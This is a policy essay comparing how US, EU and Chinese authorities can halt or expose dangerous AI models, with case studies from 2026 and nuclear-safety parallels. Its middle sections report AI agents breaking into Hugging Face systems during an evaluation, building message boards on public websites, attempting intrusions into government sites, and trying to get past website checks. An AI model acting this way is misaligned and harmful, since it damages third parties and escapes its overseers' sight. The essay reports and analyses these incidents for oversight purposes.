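|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs an order asking developers for voluntary early access |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce sends its letter and Anthropic withdraws both models |
| 26 June | Commerce allows selected US organisations to use Mythos 5; OpenAI limits its release of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
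| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release |

While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The order led to a stronger safeguard, though against a danger that Anthropic considers minor.

### An export without anything leaving the country

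Export controls normally keep goods, software and technical knowledge from reaching foreign buyers. The Commerce Department can impose one on a single company by sending an unpublished "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once. It has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains.

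The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of named countries such as China and Russia, though Commerce used it to restrict access for foreigners from every country.

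The harder legal problem is that using a chatbot may not count as an export. When a user in Toronto sends a question and gets an answer, the model's weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated this kind of remote access to software as outside export controls. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to cover remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have that power.

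Commerce could reply that access might let foreigners copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training a rival model on a large number of its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* disputes this. Programmers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some individual answers might be controlled technology because they help someone build a cyberweapon, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole.

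A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's legal authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. A questionable order can therefore have its full effect before the courts rule on whether it is legal.

Export law also gives companies less protection than most regulation does. The 2018 act exempts Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which American courts usually use to strike down arbitrary agency decisions. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but both are harder to prove than arbitrariness. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export control bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

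### A voluntary system with a threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Section 3(c) says that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out. A group led by the National Security Agency, America's electronic intelligence service, was to work out the details.

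OpenAI, the next company to launch a major model, had planned open access to GPT-5.6. On 26 June, however, it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government had requested this arrangement. OpenAI accepted it as the fastest way to a broad release, but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

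Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democrats, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public gets it. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

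The evidence for this is strong but limited to two companies. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic refused a request and received an order. OpenAI agreed to a request and got clearance within two weeks. No developer has openly refused a request under the finished framework, so it is unclear whether officials would use export controls again.

The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) writes that outsiders still do not know which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether a developer may also share a model with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that officials were still refusing to release details.

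Developers cannot aim for a safety standard they have not seen, and secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. In the August article, Conner imagines officials approving the Republican Party as a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election, while rejecting the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions that officials must disclose and courts can review.

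### Leniency and crackdown in China

Chinese officials have at least as much power to stop a company, but they use it unevenly. In *High Wire* (2024), a book on how China regulates its technology companies, the legal scholar Angela Zhang tries to explain why by describing a cycle that starts with the country's top leaders.

While the leaders want growth, agencies hesitate to restrain a favoured industry, and companies take advantage of the weak enforcement. Problems build up because officials have little reason to report them. Once the leaders show alarm, agencies compete to prove their loyalty and crack down all at once. The crackdown frightens investors and slows the economy, so the leaders call for moderation and the agencies ease enforcement.

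Zhang's best-known example is Ant Group, the payments and lending company that grew out of Alibaba. In 2020 Ant arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer credit but kept only about 2% on its own books, so banks and other investors bore nearly all the losses from defaults. Regulators had known about this for years, but on 21 October the securities regulator approved Ant's plan to sell shares in Shanghai, part of a two-city share sale worth more than $34 billion, the largest ever attempted.

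In a speech three days later, Ant's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators and accused Chinese banks of having a pawnshop mentality. Officials summoned Ma on 2 November and published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30% of each joint loan. The Shanghai exchange suspended the sale on 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin. The regulatory campaign spread to other technology companies and ended only in 2023, when regulators fined Ant about 7.1 billion yuan and signalled support for the industry.

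The financial risk was real, but the timing suggests that the speech mattered too. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed, because the officials who made the decision never had to explain it. The motives in the Anthropic case were similarly mixed. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

In a 2024 article on Chinese AI regulation, Zhang argues that AI is in the lenient part of the cycle. The government signals support for the industry through its rules and enforces them lightly, which could let dangers grow until they cause an accident. The theory would then predict a harsh response, but a response after the accident is of little use against a danger that must be stopped the first time.

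### Whether Beijing has stopped a dangerous model

Chinese officials can keep a public chatbot from launching by withholding its registration, and they have closed unregistered services. The publicly known cases concern content, labels, data and the emotional effects of companion apps. In none of them did authorities block or withdraw a model because it could help with a weapon or a major cyberattack, or because it might escape control.

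The public record cannot settle the matter because it does not capture informal pressure. Chinese models have also trailed the leading American ones, so Beijing may have had fewer reasons to act. Still, Anthropic's tests suggest that Kimi K2.7 had the capability that prompted Washington to act against Fable 5, and Beijing took no known action against Kimi. Washington took no known action against GPT-5.5, which also had that capability.

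On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on servers abroad. The controls would not apply to foreigners who use a model in China through a website, app or API. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

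The ministry lists preventing misuse among its aims, but the draft is better suited to keeping valuable technology under Chinese control. A foreign criminal could still use a restricted model through its API to get help with a cyberattack, whereas the US government's letter to Anthropic cut off that kind of access. Neither the draft nor the letter sets a threshold for how dangerous a model must be before it is restricted.

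Developers in China already have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, although the list is not yet final, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If officials later decide that a model is too dangerous to leave China, they will have a legal way to delay its export, but they would still need another power to stop its release within China.

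### The slower European route

The AI Act limits how the European Commission can use its power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office usually starts by asking for documents. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make any promises the developer makes there binding.

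The Commission can demand new safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Act sets no such condition for a recall, which need only be necessary and appropriate. The Commission must give its reasons. It must also give the developer at least ten working days to respond, except in an emergency.

The developer can then ask the EU's courts to annul the decision, which stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. The Commission enforces its demands through fines and cannot itself switch a model off, so a company willing to pay the fines could in theory keep selling the model for a while.

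The EU has not yet used these powers to remove a model, but national regulators in Europe have acted quickly under other laws. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data because of concerns about privacy and age checks, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic had been in a dispute with the US government for months when the June letter arrived. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 but prohibited the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to demand that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree, but it refused.

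On 3 March Hegseth declared that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and its contractors could not use Claude in their work for the department.

The Pentagon relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it got opposite results:

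| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | a defence procurement statute | a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| **Early ruling** | 26 March: judge blocks the label | 8 April: court leaves the label in place but speeds up the case |
| **Later ruling** | August: label unlawful | 25 September: label upheld, 2 votes to 1 |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found in March that the department was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that she called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning punishment for constitutionally protected speech. She also found that the department had not shown that a company with usage limits might later sabotage its systems. In August, Lin ruled that the government could not impose "sweeping penalties" mainly because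 of Anthropic's criticism, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

In the Washington appeals court, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, argued that Anthropic might add new restrictions later and that the Pentagon could no longer trust it. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that the Pentagon could have just stopped buying Claude, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Two of the three judges sided with the Pentagon, finding "ample support" for its view of the security risk. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it was considering further review.

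A military has good reason to avoid a supplier that might switch off a tool or limit its use during an operation. That is a better reason for ending a contract than for labeling the company a security threat, which can drive away customers with no ties to the Pentagon.

### Who can contest an order

A Chinese developer can also ask an agency to reconsider a decision, or sue under the Administrative Litigation Law of 1989. People and companies bring hundreds of thousands of such suits a year, mostly against local governments over matters such as land and benefits. But Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, and the CAC is also the office of a party commission, so a judge would have little freedom to overrule it on a matter the leadership cares about.

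A company that receives an informal instruction has no written decision to challenge. Developers also need officials' goodwill for their next product. In earlier research on Chinese antitrust cases, Zhang found that companies rarely went to court even when they faced heavy penalties. When regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in 2021, the company publicly accepted the decision and promised to improve.

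| | United States | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickest way to stop a model | export-control letter | order to restrict, withdraw or recall | informal instruction or suspension |
| Hearing before an order | none in June 2026 | normally at least 10 working days to respond | none for an informal instruction |
| Independent court | yes, with limited review of export controls | yes | no |
| Known use over catastrophic risk | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | none | none |

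Anthropic negotiated with the government over Fable 5 instead of waiting for an American court to lift the restrictions. But Lin's first ruling in the Pentagon dispute came 17 days after Anthropic sued, so courts can sometimes act soon enough to make a difference. The company could also criticise the June order publicly without risking its right to operate, whereas Ma lost a record share sale soon after criticising Chinese regulators in a speech. Bloomberg published the secret letter within four days, and members of Congress questioned Kessler about it in July.

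### What discretion teaches developers

If officials can pull a model at any time, a developer has reason to fix weaknesses before officials notice them. A broad power can also cover dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. Consistent with this argument, Anthropic promised the government after June that it would provide earlier access to models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research. But it had already worked with official testers for nearly two years, so the order probably strengthened an existing practice.

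The threat of a forced withdrawal encourages careful testing only if carefully tested models are less likely to be withdrawn. Suppose a withdrawal would cost a developer $1 billion. If officials withdraw 30% of carelessly tested models and 10% of carefully tested ones, careful testing saves the developer an average of $200 million. If they withdraw 20% of both because they act on rumours or grudges, careful testing saves nothing. And if refusing to help with autonomous weapons raises the chance of a withdrawal from 10% to 25%, that safety limit costs the developer an average of $150 million.

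The Pentagon dispute gives American developers some reason to fear the last of these outcomes. Anthropic kept two limits on how the military could use its model and lost access to defence work. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic. Just Security found no clear reason why the June order singled out Anthropic's models, and noted speculation that the government was targeting the company. The evidence does not prove that the June order was retaliation, but the suspicion alone could deter rivals from setting similar limits.

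The order may also discourage people from looking for flaws. Amazon's researchers found a weakness in a partner's model, and the model was no longer available three days after its launch. Another company might keep such a report to itself, or word it so mildly that officials ignore it.

Public criteria would reduce these problems while keeping the government's power to stop a release. Amodei had argued days before the letter that the government should be able to block a model when outside assessors find unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic is now drafting a scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would rate a bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure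 because weaker models could do the same. Officials who disagreed would have to give reasons, which a court could review.

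## Who can discover a danger and make it known

Officials can stop a dangerous model only if they learn about the danger. In the Fable 5 case, they learned of it because researchers at Amazon, not government inspectors, had found a weakness. Many people outside the government can report such a danger at an American developer, but fewer can do so at a Chinese one, and much of what those people know reaches officials in private.

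### Patrols and alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways for a legislature to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, visiting sites and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, they make it possible for citizens and interest groups to find problems and complain. This requires access to information, the right to challenge decisions in court, and help for people who want to organise, according to Magazinnik's MIT lecture course *Introduction to the American Political Process*.

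McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress prefer responding to alarms raised by outsiders over patrolling for problems themselves. Patrols take a lot of time and often turn up problems that no voter cares about. With alarms, outsiders do most of the searching, and legislators can take credit for helping whoever complained.

The distinction between official inspections and alarms raised by others also applies to AI developers. The EU's AI Office inspects when it tests a model, as does the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) when it checks the assessment of a chatbot. Employees, hacked companies and bereaved families can raise alarms.

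Oversight that relies on people reporting problems works best when somebody has already been harmed. If an unreleased model can help a novice make a virus, there is no victim to complain, and only a few people are in a position to notice. Routine inspections therefore matter more for catastrophic risk than for most other harms. But inspectors tend to find only what they look for, and China's 31-item list does not include this kind of risk.

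### What fear does to information

Autocrats can order as many inspections as they like, but they have more trouble getting people to report problems unprompted. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe argued that people who fear a ruler hide their real opinions, so a more powerful ruler knows less about what they think. Officials and managers have a similar reason to hide failures.

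Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turned this argument into a mathematical model. A popular ruler always sees public support. An unpopular ruler sees it with probability *q*, which rises with repression because frightened people pretend. If the ruler starts out believing that the chance of being popular is *p*, then after seeing support the estimate becomes

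*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

As *q* approaches 1, the estimate falls back to *p*, and the ruler has learned almost nothing.

The same formula can describe safety reports. Suppose a minister believes that 80% of new models are safe, and safe models always get a clean report. A clean report raises the minister's confidence that a model is safe to about 98% if developers hide serious flaws 10% of the time, but only to about 83% if they hide them 80% of the time. In the second case, the minister must either hold back models that are probably safe or accept that about one in six has a serious flaw.

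Gehlbach and colleagues also found that more repression does not always leave a ruler less secure, because a very repressive ruler can easily crack down whether or not there is a threat. A government could likewise make up for bad information about AI by stopping far too many models, but this would hurt a country that wants its AI industry to grow.

A ruler can also learn more by giving journalists some freedom. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2009), in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*, argue that critical reporting shows rulers which officials are failing, but also helps citizens organise against them. Rulers with plenty of oil depend less on competent officials, so they gain less from a free press. Consistent with this argument, oil-rich autocracies tend to have less media freedom. China needs competent officials to keep its economy growing, so its leaders have some reason to tolerate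 critical reporting. Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, suggests that they can allow reports on local wrongdoing and tighten control when discontent grows.

Local officials can block a warning that the central government would want to hear. In December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, told colleagues in a private chat group about patients with an illness resembling SARS. Police reprimanded him for spreading rumours. After the 2003 SARS epidemic, China had built a system for hospitals to report outbreaks directly to Beijing, but the New York Times later reported that local health officials had kept early cases out of it. The police withdrew the reprimand in March 2020, after Li had died of the disease and the public had protested online.

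### What extra channels are worth

Suppose a model has a dangerous fault, and that staff, journalists, outside researchers, people who sue, and regulators each have an independent 20% chance of discovering it and making it known. The chance that at least one of these five groups does so is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. With only two groups, the chance is 1 − 0.8^2, or 36%.

In practice, the channels depend on one another. Journalists get much of their information from staff, and lawyers get much of theirs from journalists. Some faults also leave no evidence. The table keeps each channel's overall chance at 20% but varies how often a fault leaves evidence.

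| How often the fault leaves evidence | Each channel's chance when it does | Five channels | Two channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | 20% | 67% | 36% |
| half the time | 40% | 46% | 32% |
| a quarter of the time | 80% | 25% | 24% |

In the last case, the three extra channels add almost nothing. An autocracy could also compensate for having fewer channels by improving them, since two independent channels that each catch 43% of faults do as well as five that each catch 20%. Extra channels also produce more false alarms. If each channel wrongly flags 5% of safe models, five channels together will wrongly flag 23% and two will wrongly flag 10%.

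Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI, but the calculation suggests that it matters whether a country's channels draw on different evidence, as well as how many it has.

### How outsiders uncovered the 2026 incidents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The company had contained the attack and told the police, but did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Although OpenAI said its security team had also noticed the unusual activity, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, the public first heard of the attack from Hugging Face.

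Other AI executives then demanded more details. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident. The company promised a technical report after finishing its review.

Outside researchers later published evidence that OpenAI's agents had built message boards on public websites while doing ordinary search tasks. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that the company knew about this before the Hugging Face attack. Part of his evidence is that OpenAI's internet addresses had visited one of the sites just before activity there stopped. He also says OpenAI excluded the episode from the scope of investigations by two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood. This is a commentator's inference, but it illustrates why a developer's own disclosures are not enough.

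Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found more incidents in public web records. Their study, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, published by the research lab Transluce, describes failed attempts by AI agents to hack the US Education Department and Canada's national library. The researchers found no sign that the agents had obtained private information. They suspected the agents were OpenAI's but could not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. The attempts in Canada took place in May and June, but Transluce reported them to the Canadian government only on 28 September, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

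Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had behaved problematically. Many were not yet public. But some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and most had caused no known harm.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models the day after it disclosed its agents' unexpected activity on US government websites. Public pressure may have contributed to the pause, but it may not have been the main cause, because the company was already reviewing its agents' behaviour.

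Outsiders can watch Chinese models in the same way. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a case in which models from MiniMax and Zhipu, along with xAI's Grok, tried to get past checks on a US Environmental Protection Agency website during benchmark tests. The researchers did not establish that any attempt succeeded. Chinese censors cannot prevent an American lab from publishing such a finding, and anyone can download an open-weight model and test it. But both methods work only on models that outsiders can reach or that leave traces on the internet, so neither would reveal a dangerous result from a company's internal tests.

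### Staff who speak and staff who cannot

Staff are the most likely to know about a dangerous result. Some can persuade their employer without going public. ABC News reported that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns.

Others talk to journalists. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed their employers' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared executives would put profit before safety.

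Readers cannot check how dangerous the models are, because the sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot test the models. Both companies responded publicly to the article. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. California's whistleblower clause does not mention journalists, so employees who speak to them take a risk.

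Developers have also used contracts to keep former staff quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from disclosing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign. After the report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised, and the company released most former employees from the promise. OpenAI had imposed these restrictions without any help from the government, and press coverage ended the practice within days.

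Meta has gone further and enforced such a promise. In March 2025 it persuaded an arbitrator to bar Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting a critical memoir. She still testified before a Senate committee the following month. Her complaints were mostly not about AI safety, but a researcher who signed similar terms would face the same threat.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine developers, says Meta's written whistleblowing policy is reasonable but that the company undermines it by how it treats critics. The institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at Zhipu, and urged Alibaba and DeepSeek to create and publicise a policy. But being in a democracy does not guarantee good governance, since xAI and the French company Mistral both got an F for governance and accountability, the part of the index that includes whistleblowing.

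### What a lawsuit can bring out

A court can force a company to hand over documents and make its managers answer questions under oath. Families have used this power after deaths they blame on chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The company promised parental controls a week later and introduced them in September. The Future of Life Institute reports that such suits against OpenAI, Google and others have multiplied.

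In these cases the families often have records of the conversations, so they can show what the chatbot said without a leak. But many lawsuits are settled, and the company's internal documents may then never become public. Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle several cases in January 2026.

In November 2026 four nonprofits sued five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to stop them from developing more powerful models (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Because California's unfair competition law covers many kinds of unlawful or unfair business conduct, the nonprofits can try to use it before a catastrophe. They still have to convince a judge that they have the right to sue and that a court should decide such a question.

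The complaint relies heavily on information that others had already made public. Its opening pages cite the New York Times, the BBC, ABC News and Reuters for the incidents, and executives' warnings for the wider danger. Developers or outside researchers had disclosed some of those incidents. Without these disclosures and the press coverage, the nonprofits would have had a weaker case. The lawsuit could still produce new evidence, because the nonprofits can demand OpenAI's records if the case goes far enough. Those records might show, for example, whether OpenAI took days to discover the Hugging Face attack, as the nonprofits allege.

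Anthropic warned in a document it filed before selling shares to the public that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Securities law gives companies a reason to disclose such risks, because investors can sue over misleading omissions. Zhipu and MiniMax also had to describe their risks to investors when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, but DeepSeek has no such duty.

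### What is known about China, and what is hidden

Chinese developers must report illegal content and users' illegal activity to the authorities, who do not routinely publish the reports. A company that can report confidentially may tell a regulator about a fault it would hide from customers. But outsiders do not know how many reports the authorities receive, whether any concern catastrophic risk, or what officials do with them.

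China also has independent testing. Concordia AI, based in Beijing, runs a public platform that monitors the risks of frontier models. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia launched the latest version of the platform at the government-backed World AI Conference, so officials evidently tolerate some technical criticism of AI models. They might be less tolerant of a report accusing a particular ministry of ignoring a danger.

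China's State Council also called in 2019 for large rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations or major hidden risks. A group of legal scholars led by Zhou Hui applied the idea to AI in March 2025, in the third version of a model law that is not an official draft. According to AI Safety in China, Article 70 would protect people who report major harms, security risks or deliberate distortion of safety assessments. Developers would need internal reporting systems, government departments would have to open their own reporting channels, and employers who retaliated would face penalties. The proposal partly overlaps with California's law, but its government channels would bring information to officials rather than to the public.

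The press is much more restricted. Online outlets need a licence to publish news, and private investors may not run news-gathering operations. Reporters Without Borders ranked China 178th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025. Chinese business journalists can still report in detail on subjects that officials consider safe, as they did on DeepSeek's shareholders. It would be riskier for both journalists and their sources to reveal that employees feared their company's models, especially if the government regarded the company as a national champion.

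Chinese AI staff may also have fewer chances to talk to foreigners. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. The Information reported that DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and outsiders cannot tell how many people such limits affect. The limits would make it harder for Chinese and foreign researchers to compare safety problems in private, and those conversations can matter even when nobody wants to be a whistleblower.

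No account of staff fears comparable to Mills's seems to have emerged from a Chinese developer. That is weak evidence that Chinese staff are less worried. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of having a serious internal dispute over safety. If half of such disputes would reach the press, the absence of reports lowers that chance to 33%. If only one in twenty would, the chance falls only to 49%. Like Wintrobe's dictator, foreign analysts can learn little from silence if people rarely speak out.

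### Secrecy in a democracy

A democracy can keep a danger hidden in the name of national security. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued the government. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted that the government could withhold military secrets from a trial. Decades later, the daughter of one of the engineers found the report, which the Air Force had since declassified. It described maintenance failures, including missing heat shields, but gave no details of the secret equipment.

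Military use of AI creates a similar problem. Journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in an American strike on Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, according to the Future of Life Institute. If a developer does not know how its system was used, its safety staff cannot investigate, and outside researchers have even less information.

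Congress and inspectors general, the officials who investigate wrongdoing inside federal departments, can see some classified information. But President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. Employees who take classified information to a journalist rather than to Congress or an inspector general risk prosecution.

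Secrecy can also make testing better. Weapons scientists have knowledge that outside labs should not have, and publishing the details of a dangerous test could help an attacker. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models and helped build a filter for dangerous nuclear questions, work that few private researchers could have done as well.

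Mills reports that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI now want to keep future frontier models inside the companies. If the government also classified the work, customers, outside researchers and most journalists would lose access to the models, leaving only staff and a few officials with security clearances. In the example of independent channels, that would cut the chance of exposing a fault from 67% to 36%, unless the officials were much better at finding faults than the people they replaced.

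## Nuclear safety under state and private operators

Government-owned nuclear plants hid serious contamination for about as long in the United States as in the Soviet Union. The three best-known reactor accidents all followed warnings that somebody failed to act on, and two happened at private companies in democracies. The democracies did better at finding out what had gone wrong.

### Hanford and Mayak

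Hanford and Mayak both made plutonium for nuclear weapons. DuPont and later General Electric ran Hanford for the US government, while the Soviet state ran Mayak itself.

The historian Kate Brown compared the two plants in *Plutopia* (2013). In a 2017 Carnegie Council interview, also titled *Plutopia*, she estimates that each plant released about 350 million curies (a unit of radioactivity) over four decades, almost four times as much as Chernobyl. Most of this radioactivity came from normal operation, and the total includes waste that workers put into trenches and holes in the ground.

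The comparison with Chernobyl depends on what one counts. Brown puts the release from that accident at 50 to 100 million curies, but the UN-backed Chernobyl Forum's figure, which includes short-lived gases, is about 380 million. Curies are also a poor measure of harm, since waste in a trench exposes fewer people than waste in drinking water.

| | Hanford | Mayak |
|---|---|---|
| **Plutonium production began** | 1944 | 1948 |
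| **Main early release** | 685,000 curies of iodine into the air, 1944–47 | over 2.7 million curies into a river, 1949–56 |
| **Best-known single event** | deliberate release of 8,000 to 11,000 curies of iodine, 1949 | explosion releasing 20 million curies, 1957 |
| **Government disclosed that event** | 1986 | 1989 |

At Mayak, the plant emptied liquid waste into the Techa, a small river from which villagers drank. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009), a review from Norway's radiation authority, puts the population of the riverside villages at about 28,000. The Soviet authorities began moving residents away in 1953 and eventually moved about 7,500, after they had received most of their dose. Average doses in the evacuated villages ranged from 35 to 1,700 millisieverts, compared with the 2 or 3 a year that most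 people receive from natural sources.

In September 1957 a waste tank's cooling system failed and the tank exploded. About 90% of the radioactivity fell close to the site, and the rest drifted over an area where 270,000 people lived. The authorities evacuated about 10,200 of them. They emptied the worst-hit settlements within ten days, but people in some others waited up to 250 days, according to *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*.

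Hanford released most of its iodine during the wartime rush to build the bomb. ACHRE, a committee that President Clinton set up to investigate Cold War radiation experiments, reports that after the war, advisers to the new Atomic Energy Commission concluded that wartime risks were no longer appropriate. The plant let its fuel cool for longer before processing it and fitted scrubbers to clean the exhaust gas. By 1949 daily iodine emissions had fallen to a thousandth of their peak.

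That December, Hanford suspended these precautions for an experiment called the Green Run. The Air Force wanted to learn how to find Soviet plutonium plants by the gases they gave off, and Hanford's gases had become too clean to track. Workers processed fuel that had cooled for 16 days instead of 90 or more, and left the scrubbers off. According to *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the plant released about 7,800 curies of iodine, roughly twice what the planners had predicted. A later calculation raised the figure to 11,000.

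During the Green Run, the weather kept the cloud near the ground, and iodine in some animals' thyroids reached 80 times the site's own limit. Nobody warned the residents. Hanford's manager wrote afterwards that the plant's safety divisions would resist a repeat. The Green Run accounted for only about 1% of the iodine that Hanford released in the 1940s, but it matters here because Hanford's staff already knew how to prevent the release.

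People near Mayak received much higher doses than people near Hanford. A federally funded study of 3,440 people who had lived near Hanford as children estimated an average thyroid dose equivalent to about 7 millisieverts for the whole body, and found no link between dose and thyroid disease. Soviet indifference to the villagers may explain part of the gap. But Mayak also started later and was racing to catch up, and Hanford's own iodine releases were highest when it was racing. Mayak's waste also went into the Techa, a far smaller river than the Columbia, which carried Hanford's waste away.

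### Four decades of silence

Officials at both plants deceived the people who lived nearby. In 1946 a Hanford biologist visited farms under a false name, posing as a government livestock expert to secretly measure iodine in the animals' thyroids. In 1954 managers considered closing parts of the Columbia River to fishing but worried about the public reaction and revealing how much plutonium they made. According to ACHRE, the plant gave the public no figures or warning about contaminated fish until many years later.

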